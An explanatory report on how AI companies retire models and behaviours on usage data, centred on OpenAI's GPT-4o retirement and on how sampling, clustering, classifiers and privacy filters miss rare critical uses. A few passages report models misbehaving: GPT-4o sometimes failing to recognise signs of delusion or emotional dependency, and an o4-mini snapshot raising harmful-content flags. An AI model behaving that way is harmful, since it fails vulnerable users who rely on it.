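# Retiring AI models, features and safety behaviours on usage data, and the rare critical uses that can be lost

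## How AI companies retire models, features and behaviours

Companies that sell access to AI models regularly withdraw older ones, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all do so several times a year. Most people reach these models through either a chat product such as ChatGPT or an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send requests to a model. In both cases the model runs on the company's machines, so users cannot keep a copy running after the company switches it off. Companies also remove product features and change how models behave, for instance whether a model adds a warning to an answer about medicines.

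Companies often cite low usage when they withdraw a model, feature or behaviour. The figure may well be right, but the withdrawal may still seriously harm someone. A *rare critical use* is a use that makes up a tiny share of traffic but whose loss would seriously harm the person or work concerned. Suppose a stroke has left a woman with slurred speech, and she dictates to one particular model, which turns what she says into sentences her pharmacist can follow. She does this twenty times a day on a service that handles ten million conversations a day, so she accounts for two conversations in a million. Newer models change her meaning when they tidy her phrases, which is dangerous when she is talking about a dose. She is a *dependent*, which here means any person, program or study that would fail or suffer if the model went away. A *substitute* would be another model, feature or service that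 does the same job for her. Turning her speech into clear sentences is a *regression*, a task that the old model handled well and its replacement handles worse.

### The vocabulary

*Deprecation* is a company's announcement that it will withdraw a model or feature that still works. *Shutdown* is the date from which requests to that model or feature fail or are redirected. *Retirement* is the whole process from deprecation to shutdown.

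AI companies do not use "deprecated" and "retired" consistently. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, a deprecated model still works and a retired one does not. Google's *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of its deprecations page, also separates the announcement from the shutdown. But OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* uses "deprecated in ChatGPT" for GPT-4o's removal from the product on 13 February 2026. Readers who see "deprecated" in a notice therefore have to check whether the model is still available.

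Companies also shut models down in two different ways. A request to a retired Claude model returns an error, so the developer finds out at once. Google has lately preferred to reroute requests on its Gemini API. Since 8 October 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the developer's program keeps running, but with a different model. In the invented case, the woman would open the same app and find it expressing things she did not mean.

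A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a model that developers can request by name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Other names can be switched from one model to another. Google switched its label gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a developer who relied on it changed models twice without any deprecation.

Companies make these decisions using *telemetry*, the usage data that a service records automatically, such as which model answered and how often. Anthropic lets customers download a file that breaks down their own usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies a customer's program. *Usage share* is the fraction of users, conversations or requests that involve a given model or feature.

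Retirement often applies to only one product or service. GPT-4o stayed available in OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT, and Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own schedule for the same models. A statement that a model has been retired is therefore incomplete unless it gives the product and the date.

### Models, features and behaviours

Model versions are easier to retire in an orderly way than features or behaviours, because each version has a name that a company can list in a table with a retirement date and a recommended replacement.

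Companies usually announce the removal of product features too, though they may do so on the day they remove them. Canvas, a ChatGPT workspace for editing a document or code alongside the conversation, stopped working with the GPT-5.5 models on 28 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Paying users could keep using it through older models until OpenAI retired those. OpenAI has been more gradual with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. According to the 26 October 2026 entry in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, users in affected business workspaces can no longer create custom GPTs but can keep using existing ones until a later retirement date.

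A retired feature can be as small as a single setting. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 returns an error message for any request that sets "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The company documents the change.

Behaviours are harder to track because they have no price-list entry or version number. A warning, a refusal to help with something dangerous or a habit of asking before acting comes from the model's training and settings, and an update can change it while the model's name stays the same. Companies sometimes mention these changes. On 3 March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI made the announcement when it released the update and did not list the caveats that had gone. Most readers were probably glad to be rid of them, but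 someone who needed one of them could not tell from the announcement that it was gone.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI changed without notice how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. It shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so users who had chosen it for the most thorough reasoning got less reasoning for 25 days. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February and explained the error in a note that day.

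That episode concerned effort, but an earlier one was closer to a safety problem. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, the marks that a filter puts on possibly harmful material. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of responses, but it apparently changed another behaviour too. OpenAI caught this because it was already counting the flags, and it would have had no such alarm for a behaviour that nobody counted.

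Retiring a model also withdraws all of its behaviours at once. The replacement may refuse different requests and warn about different things, but the notice to customers typically gives only the replacement's name.

### What it costs to keep an old model

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls retiring models "currently necessary" because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow "roughly linearly" with the number of models.

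The reason lies in the hardware. A large model can answer only while its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, sit in the memory of specialised chips. Chips that hold one model cannot answer for another until someone reloads them. So each model needs some minimum set of chips however few people use it, and a few spare in case of failure. Call the monthly cost of this standing arrangement F, the extra cost of answering one request v, and the number of requests in the month u. The average cost of a request is then

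v + F/u.

For a popular model the second term is negligible. If traffic falls to a fortieth and the company cannot reduce F any further, the second term becomes forty times as large. The standing costs of n models add up to about n × F, which is the linear growth that Anthropic describes. Anthropic gives no figure for F, so outsiders cannot judge how large these costs are. Most of the expense comes from keeping models ready to answer. Storage is a minor part of it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models and calls that step low-cost.

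Keeping an old model available takes engineers' time as well as chips. Engineers have to build and test each feature for each model, so ten features and ten models make a hundred combinations, and every old model that stays adds ten. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, the model could not generate images or use canvas, and the company had turned off temporary chats for it while working on a technical problem.

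Companies also retire models because computing capacity is limited. Anthropic says that it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, to keep enough capacity for old and new work. It stressed that the models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash forty-five days later, on 2 November, and the rerouting of their traffic from 1 December. The small 2.5 Flash-Lite remained available.

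### The pace of retirement

Anthropic lists eight models that it retired between January and November 2026. The last of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped working on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in its snapshot name. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027.

Google now replaces some models within about two months of release. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began rerouting its traffic eight weeks later. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 13 October as its most capable model, was already deprecated on 1 December, and from 15 December requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, lasted almost sixteen months before its shutdown in June 2026. Developers' code should need little change for the move from Argon to Carbon, because both accept the same form of request, and they cost the same per token (the word-fragment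 by which companies charge). But Google warns, according to Releasebot, that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on a complex task, which makes the answer slower and more expensive. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach users on 9 July 2026. OpenAI is aiming to remove it from ordinary chat on 23 December, with some exceptions, according to the November entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

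The best market-wide measurements come from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, and tracked each model version's share of the marketplace's revenue as the version aged. Among the most capable versions, the median version lost half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Most of the loss went to newer models from rival companies. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of eleven months, when it had about a fortieth of its peak share left, and stopped serving it after sixteen months.

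OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so they leave old models sooner than most. Zhang and colleagues expect large businesses with tested systems to move more slowly, and such businesses mostly buy elsewhere. Even so, nearly every model has a low share of usage by the time its maker wants to retire it. Low usage is normal for a year-old model, so it does little to identify the models that somebody still badly needs.

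### Low usage as a stated reason

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models from ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 on 27 June and the reasoning model o3 on 26 August. It wrote that it was continuing to retire "older models with limited usage" so that it could better serve its newest ones. The API was unaffected at that point. Park (2026) reported in *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today* that o3 left ChatGPT on schedule, with a shutdown in the API due in December.

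The announcement gave no number for the "limited usage" of o3 and GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant a thousand people or a million, or whether OpenAI was counting people at all. Four months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had given a figure of 0.1 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also helped to limit usage of o3 and GPT-4.5, because by May only paying customers could reach them, and only through a settings menu.

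Even that one sentence gives the needs of newer models as a reason alongside usage. Other notices don't mention usage. In an email to developers, which appeared on its forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said another group of shutdowns was meant to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". On its deprecations page, Anthropic cites capacity and safer, more capable successors. A fair reading is that cost and capacity explain why a company retires models at all, while usage helps it choose which ones to retire next.

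A version's falling market share is weak evidence that its users have left. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so a version could lose most of its share while its earnings held steady. Zhang and colleagues found that among leading versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8 percent less on the platform than it had before. The drop is 39 percent under a different definition of a leading version, and would be 67 to 78 percent if the market had grown only as fast as the biggest developers' revenue. All of these drops are smaller than the 96 percent fall in share.

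The decline also varies widely by type of work. A leading version's share halved in nine weeks in programming, which accounts for half of the marketplace's classified traffic, and in seven months in role-play. In translation, the share did not decline. Because translation is a small part of the total, a model's overall share could fall sharply even if everyone who uses it for translation stayed.

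## What a usage share counts, shown on GPT-4o

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it published a usage figure for the model, which companies seldom do. On 29 January 2026 it wrote that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Depending on how OpenAI calculated the share, that could mean about 130,000 or 900,000 people a day. Among people who could choose the model, the share was several times higher and may have reached 2 percent.

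### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default, the model that answers unless the user picks another. According to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was the default for 451 days, the longest run of any model excluding the original ChatGPT model.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and its old GPT-4o conversations then opened in GPT-5.

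Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the decision that month in an interview with The Verge, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. He said OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler, because ordinary users found it overwhelming to work out which model suited which question. OpenAI had kept the old models for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, and Turley said "the miss" was not realising how many heavy users were on other plans. OpenAI misjudged this even though it had usage records for all of those plans.

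Users protested, and within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on Reddit to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. He added that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". GPT-4o came back that weekend behind a setting called "show legacy models", according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI moved it into the picker, the menu for selecting a model, for all paying customers, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

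OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, fifteen days after announcing the retirement on 29 January. By Wu's count, the model had been out for 641 days. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using it inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI.

### Who is in the denominator?

OpenAI's 0.1 percent is the number of people who chose GPT-4o on a given day divided by the number of users. OpenAI did not publish the number of users, and "users" could mean everyone who opened ChatGPT that day or everyone who opened it that week.

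Outsiders have had to supply the total number of users themselves. Altman had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, a figure given in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). With that total, 0.1 percent is 800,000 people a day. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million, which would make 0.1 percent more than 900,000.

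Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that about 100,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, based on 100 million daily users. That user count looks too low. Everyone in a weekly count was active on at least one of the seven days, so the average daily count must be at least a seventh of the weekly total. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 129 million a day. If both counts define an active user in the same way, at least about 129,000 people were choosing GPT-4o on an average day.

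The phrase "each day" is more naturally read as meaning a share of daily users, so the true number is probably well below 900,000. A company with a thousand customers could phone its 0.1 percent, because that is one person, but even 129,000 ChatGPT users would be too many to interview, and they may be using the model for very different things.

### Who could choose the model?

Most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4o in January 2026. Only paying subscribers had the model picker, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If OpenAI calculated GPT-4o's usage share out of all users, it counted every free user the same way as a subscriber who could have chosen the model but didn't.

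The correction requires an estimate of *exposure*, the fraction of the base that had access to the model in the first place. About 35 million people paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, roughly 5 percent of weekly users, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025). The proportion was still about 5 percent when weekly users had reached roughly 900 million, as reported in The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Five percent of 800 million is 40 million people. If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o each day and all of them came from those 40 million, the share among people with a choice was 2 percent. In general,

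share among those with a choice = published share ÷ exposure

and 0.1 percent divided by 5 percent is 2 percent, whatever the size of the base. The same arithmetic sets a ceiling. Had every one of the 40 million picked GPT-4o every day, OpenAI would have measured a share of 5 percent.

The 2 percent figure depends on a weekly base. Paying subscribers probably open ChatGPT more often than free users do, so they make up more than 5 percent of users on any one day, and a daily base makes the correction smaller, but only up to a point. Of 800 million weekly users, 760 million don't pay. Each of them comes on at least one day a week, so at least 109 million come on an average day. Even if all 40 million subscribers came every day, they would be 27 percent of the 149 million daily users. Dividing 0.1 percent by 27 percent gives 0.37 percent, which is still nearly four times the published share.

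| Assumed base | People choosing GPT-4o each day | People who could choose it | Share among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 million daily users, including every subscriber | 149,000 | 40 million | 0.37% |
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | 40 million | 2% |
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 59 million | 1.5% |

The last row uses the counts OpenAI published in February 2026: more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Counting all of them as able to choose GPT-4o is too high, because ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, does not include older models "such as 4o", according to an OpenAI help page. OpenAI has not published how many of the 50 million are on Go. If only 30 million people in the last row could choose GPT-4o, the share among them would double to 3 percent.

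It is less clear which business customers could choose GPT-4o. In August 2025, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* listed the Enterprise and Edu plans among those that got the model back in the picker. But OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that workspaces turn on access to older models for a limited transition period. An employee whose workspace had left it off would have had no more choice than a free user.

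OpenAI could have settled all this by publishing the share of people with GPT-4o in their model picker who used it on a given day. It can break daily usage down by plan, as Altman did in August 2025 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025) quoted him on 10 August giving separate daily shares for free users and Plus subscribers.

### What time window applies?

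OpenAI counted users by the day, which gives more weight to people who use a model often. Someone who uses GPT-4o every Sunday to draft a difficult letter to a relative is counted as a GPT-4o user one day in seven. Someone who needs it once a month is counted about one day in thirty, and otherwise falls among the 99.9 percent who didn't use it that day.

A daily count can be turned into a weekly one if the company knows how often people come back:

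people in a week = people on an average day × 7 ÷ average days of use per person

If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on an average day, and each weekly user chose it on two days, then 2.8 million different people used it that week. If every user chose it daily, the weekly total would be 800,000. OpenAI published neither the weekly total nor how often people used the model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it had a small group of devoted users or a much larger group of occasional ones. Occasional users are also harder to warn, since a person who opens the model once a month could easily have missed a fifteen-day notice.

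OpenAI also did not specify which days it had measured, or whether the share was still falling. By late January, anyone who still chose GPT-4o had had newer models available for more than five months. If the share was still falling, people were still switching, and waiting would have reduced the number affected. If it had levelled off, most people who found a newer model acceptable had probably already switched. An unusually high proportion of those remaining would then have had a reason to stay, and their usage would not have fallen further.

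### What counts as a use?

OpenAI used two measures in the same sentence, writing that the "vast majority of usage" had shifted to GPT-5.2, then its latest flagship, and that 0.1 percent of *users* still chose GPT-4o. Usage might mean messages, conversations or hours. A share of users counts each person once, however much they use the model. The woman in the invented case, who dictates twenty times a day, counts the same as someone who opens the same model by accident and closes it again.

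A model's share of messages can differ widely from its share of users. If each GPT-4o user sent five times as many messages as the average ChatGPT user, the 0.1 percent of users on GPT-4o would account for 0.5 percent of messages. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's share of messages.

The share also depends on what counts as "choosing" GPT-4o. If a teacher builds a custom GPT on GPT-4o for a class of thirty, and no student ever opens the model picker, OpenAI might count thirty users, one or none, depending on what it logs. OpenAI gave custom GPTs in business and education workspaces seven extra weeks, which suggests it expected these uses to take longer to move, but it did not say whether the 0.1 percent included them.

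The figure almost certainly left out some uses. It was a share of ChatGPT users, so it did not cover customers of other companies' products, which could use GPT-4o through the API. ChatGPT's voice and image functions ran on close relatives of GPT-4o, but OpenAI treated these as different models and kept them. A user who mostly talked to ChatGPT aloud may have thought the voice was GPT-4o and feared unnecessarily that it would be removed.

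Defining use carefully does not show a company what people are doing with its model. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in August 2025 that the "long tail" of GPT-4o conversations (the many uses that are each uncommon) was frightening, and that strange things were going on at a scale roon had not appreciated before the company tried to withdraw the model. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) preserves the post. Roon was not arguing for keeping GPT-4o, but the post is good evidence that at least one person inside the company learned about these conversations only because the removal provoked a reaction.

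### Did OpenAI steer people away?

Usage depends partly on what people want and partly on what a company offers them. OpenAI changed what it offered at least three times between August 2025 and the January announcement, and each change would tend to lower GPT-4o's share.

On 7 August OpenAI moved everybody to GPT-5 by default, and from then on a person had to act in order to use GPT-4o. Altman's figures for reasoning models show roughly how much a default matters. Before GPT-5, Plus subscribers were paying for those models and could select them in the picker, yet only 7 percent used one on a given day. GPT-5 switches to longer reasoning automatically when a question needs it, and after its launch the daily share rose to 24 percent. Among free users it rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Some of the rise may have been curiosity about a new product, but it happened within days, too quickly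 for people's questions to have become that much harder. Most of the increase among subscribers came from people who hadn't been bothering to select a reasoning model and no longer had to.

Before that, being the default had helped GPT-4o. Willison thought the old model picker was so confusing that many users stayed on GPT-4o and never encountered the better models. So GPT-4o's popularity in July 2025 overstated how many people preferred it, and by the same reasoning its 0.1 percent share in January 2026 may have understated how many would still have preferred it.

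OpenAI also restricted GPT-4o to paying users. A free user who relied on it in July had to start paying $20 a month to be counted among its users in January. If the share was calculated over all users, anyone who could not afford that was still in the total, counted as someone who had not chosen GPT-4o. Disabled people and people out of work may be over-represented in that group, though OpenAI has published nothing that would show it.

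The third change most complicates using the figure to judge rare critical uses. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models. On 2 September it announced that this could happen "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Wu). Later that month, after GPT-4o users complained, Turley explained the mechanism in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. The system examined each message separately and could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 if the message touched on a sensitive or emotional subject. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

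On 3 October OpenAI began sending such messages to GPT-5 Instant instead. It had updated this faster model with guidance from mental health experts. The change applied whenever the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. Somebody who selected GPT-4o on a very bad night might therefore have received the important answers from GPT-5 Instant.

It is unclear how OpenAI counted that person. If it logged the model selected, the person counted as a GPT-4o user even though another model answered the messages that mattered most. If it logged the model that answered, a conversation of only sensitive messages would not have counted toward GPT-4o's total. Some people may also have stopped using GPT-4o because they disliked the switching, and they would be missing under either method.

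OpenAI may well have been right to route some conversations away from GPT-4o. It had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and a person in distress should presumably get an answer from the better model. But a company that has taken a model off a certain kind of conversation cannot treat the resulting drop in use as evidence that people stopped wanting the model for those conversations. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much of the decline came from routing, the payment requirement or the change of default, because the company published only one number, from the end of the process. A series from July 2025 to January 2026, with these changes marked, would have shown how much the share fell after each.

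### OpenAI's case for retiring it

OpenAI's first reason for retiring GPT-4o was that newer models had improvements based on feedback from GPT-4o users, and its second was the 0.1 percent usage figure. It wrote that it had restored GPT-4o in August because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had then used their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had stronger support for creative work, a choice of base styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

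OpenAI added that retiring models lets it concentrate on improving the ones that most people use. None of the corrections above defeats that argument. At 2 percent, 98 of every 100 people who could have picked GPT-4o on a given day picked another model or used none, and keeping GPT-4o for the other two still used resources. People who wanted time to adapt had also been given six months since the model's return. OpenAI conceded that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users and wrote that it had not made the decision lightly.

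The claim that the newer models had absorbed the feedback is the weaker part of the case. OpenAI offered no comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o on the tasks people said they needed it for. Some GPT-4o users were still campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o when the model left ChatGPT. The feedback OpenAI described came from Plus and Pro subscribers who had spoken up. A warmth setting might satisfy a novelist who missed the old model's tone, but it would do little for someone who depended on how GPT-4o interpreted unclear speech, and that person may never have written to OpenAI.

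## Estimating uses too rare to show in the data

AI companies study users' conversations, including those of people who never contact the company, to learn what people use their models for. There are too many conversations for staff to read, so companies take a sample, have a model sort it, and publish totals only for large groups. This works well for common uses, but a rare use can be lost at any of these stages.

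### How companies sort conversations

A *classifier* is a program that puts each message into one of several predefined categories. It is now usually a language model with written instructions. In *clustering*, a program groups similar conversations without a list of categories, and the groups are named afterwards.

Anthropic uses clustering in a system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

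1. A model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into a chosen number of clusters, sometimes thousands. Every summary goes into the cluster whose centre is nearest.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
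5. A model reads some summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. A further check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.
6. Clio sorts the clusters into broader groups, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

The use by the woman with slurred speech in the invented case could be lost at several of these steps. The summary of her conversation might describe only a request to rewrite a sentence more clearly. K-means would then group her conversation with those of thousands of people polishing emails, and the cluster's title would describe the emails. If her conversations formed their own cluster, Clio would discard it because they all come from one account.

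Clio does well on common topics. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations from 20 broad categories, it put 94 percent in the right category. But the categories averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, so the test is weak evidence of how Clio handles a use that appears only twice. When Anthropic's staff checked summaries by hand, the main fault they found was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Their example is a single case of extreme misuse, but it would be just as hard to find someone with an extreme need that appears only once in the data.

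OpenAI relies on classifiers to study how people use ChatGPT. In 2025 its economists and David Deming of Harvard published a study of 1.5 million conversations, none of which they read themselves. Three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures in a dataset called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026. According to OpenAI's guide to the first version, classifiers sort 100,000 messages from each month. One classifier uses 24 narrow labels, such as translation, which OpenAI merges into seven broad topics before publication. The woman's dictation would probably be labelled as editing text the user provided, and so appear under "Writing".

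OpenAI also rounds the published shares to three decimal places, so a category with less than 0.05 percent of messages appears as zero. ChatGPT's users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. At that volume, a use could account for more than a million messages a day and still appear as zero.

The most relevant successor, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure what was at stake in each conversation. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran Clio on 249,834 Claude conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. A model judged whether a mistake in each task could be undone, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. It rated 12 percent of the tasks as high-stakes and another 44 percent as consequential, the next level down. High-stakes uses are therefore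 common as a group, even though any one may be rare.

Those percentages depend heavily on the model's judgement, which the researchers tested on only ten conversations for each question. At first the model agreed with them 56 percent of the time. They rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten, so the final score comes from the same conversations they used to improve the instructions. The study also sorts requests into 185 broad types, with an average of about 1,350 conversations in each, while a use at 1 in 100,000 would appear in two or three conversations in the entire sample.

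All of these studies leave out business accounts, and none covers apps that other companies build on the models. If the woman used a speech-therapy charity's app that sends her words to Claude through the API, Clio's published results would not include her, however large the sample was.

### No cases in a million messages

Suppose a company draws a million messages at random and finds nobody using a model to make slurred speech readable. If such messages make up a share p of the total, the chance of finding none in n messages is

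(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of seeing no cases in n random observations falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, where p is the true share. So if the true share were above 3/n, the company would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a case. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n random observations with no case, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

| Messages sampled, with no case found | Highest plausible share | Messages a day, out of 2.5 billion |
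|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 75,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 7,500 |
| 10 million | 0.3 per million | 750 |
| 750 million | 0.004 per million | 10 |

The first row is the size of one month's sample in Signals. A use that never appears in a sample of a million could account for anything from zero to 7,500 messages a day. At the upper end, the messages might come from 7,500 people who each send one, or from 375 people who each send twenty, as the woman does.

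The daily volume has probably grown since mid-2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI announced its study that year, and 1.2 billion active users by November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If each user still sends as many messages, the total is about 4.3 billion a day, and the limit from a million messages is nearly 13,000.

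The rule assumes that the company draws each message independently. A company that picks 10,000 accounts and keeps a hundred messages from each also has a million messages, but from only 10,000 people. If it finds no case, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000 accounts, which is a hundred times higher than 3 in a million.

It also assumes that the company would recognise every case it saw. If its classifier misses half of them, finding none in a million puts the upper limit on their rate at 6 per million.

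### Needs that come once a year

A usage sample misses any use that falls outside the period it covers. Suppose someone needs a model once a year, on an unpredictable day, to write to an insurer after a hospital stay. The chance that the day falls within a given 28-day window is 28/365, or 7.7 percent.

*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) uses windows of this length, comparing the activity of a 0.1 percent sample of new users over 28-day periods. If there were a thousand people like the hospital patient, a sample of that size would include one of them on average, and that person would probably have no reason to write to an insurer during the window. The chance that OpenAI would see none of the thousand writing to an insurer is about 93 percent.

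Many yearly needs come at predictable times, so a short sample can capture far more or far fewer of them depending on its dates. The conversations that Shao and colleagues studied cover fifteen days, starting ten days after the US tax filing deadline. Legal and financial guidance had the largest proportion of high-stakes conversations in the study, about 24 percent. A sample from early April would presumably have included more people who needed help with a return and had little time left to correct a mistake.

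### When most of the flags are wrong

A company that has a particular use in mind can build a classifier to look for it. If ten in a million messages involve the use, a classifier with 90 percent *sensitivity* catches nine of them. If its *false positive rate* is 0.1 percent, it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 999,990 messages, or about 1,000. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 flags, or 0.9 percent, are then correct.

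If the company counted every flag as a real case, it would overestimate the use a hundredfold. Subtracting the 1,000 expected false alarms would help only if the company knew the false positive rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.11 percent rather than 0.1 percent, there would be another hundred false alarms, ten times the number of real cases. Measuring the rate that precisely takes a lot of checking. By the rule of three, the company would have to label 3,000 ordinary messages by hand and find no false alarms just to be confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent.

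A better approach is to check the flagged messages again. At two minutes each, a person could read all 1,009 in about 34 hours, if the company's privacy rules allowed it. A second classifier with the same error rates would leave about eight real cases and one false alarm, if its errors were independent of the first's. But two language models may well misclassify the same messages, so the real result would probably be worse.

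### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

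Not all of these people depend on ChatGPT. Many would do as well with another model, and some would be better off without one. But the estimate shows that a company can measure something this rare if it decides to look. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the signs and had outside mental health experts review them. The same conversations would barely show up in ordinary usage figures. OpenAI found indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05 percent of messages, the point at which a share in Signals rounds to zero.

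OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It accepted some false positives to catch more of the real cases, and it did not publish how many. With the error rates from the previous example, a classifier applied to a million users would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Well over half the flags would be right, far more than 0.9 percent, but the number of people flagged would still be more than 50 percent higher than the number at risk. The 1.2 million is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale.

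Three months later, OpenAI published nothing comparable about the 0.1 percent of users who still chose GPT-4o each day. It had shown that it could examine a group of about that size for signs of serious need, but when it announced the model's retirement, it gave no estimate of how many of these users had such a need.

### Privacy filters

Companies remove small groups from their published results because describing them can identify people. A cluster called "letters about a rare blood disorder to a clinic in one small town" might identify a single family. Anthropic's definition of private information covers small communities as well as individuals, and Tamkin and colleagues give a village of 100 people and a business of 15 as examples.

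The same filter hides rare critical uses. Anthropic has not published a fixed minimum for Clio, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such systems, uses a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. The woman's service handles ten million conversations a day, so a one-day sample of a million would contain about two of her twenty dictations. It would take about 25 people dictating as often as she does to reach 50, and Clio would also have to group their conversations together.

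Other publishers set different limits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only totals that cover more than 200 users. In Signals, OpenAI adds random noise to its counts so the published shares reveal very little about any single message. It also merges uncommon work activities into "Other" and leaves out countries with too little data. One of OpenAI's charts of language growth includes only languages with at least a million active users. Speakers of smaller languages may have the fewest substitutes, since models often handle those languages less well.

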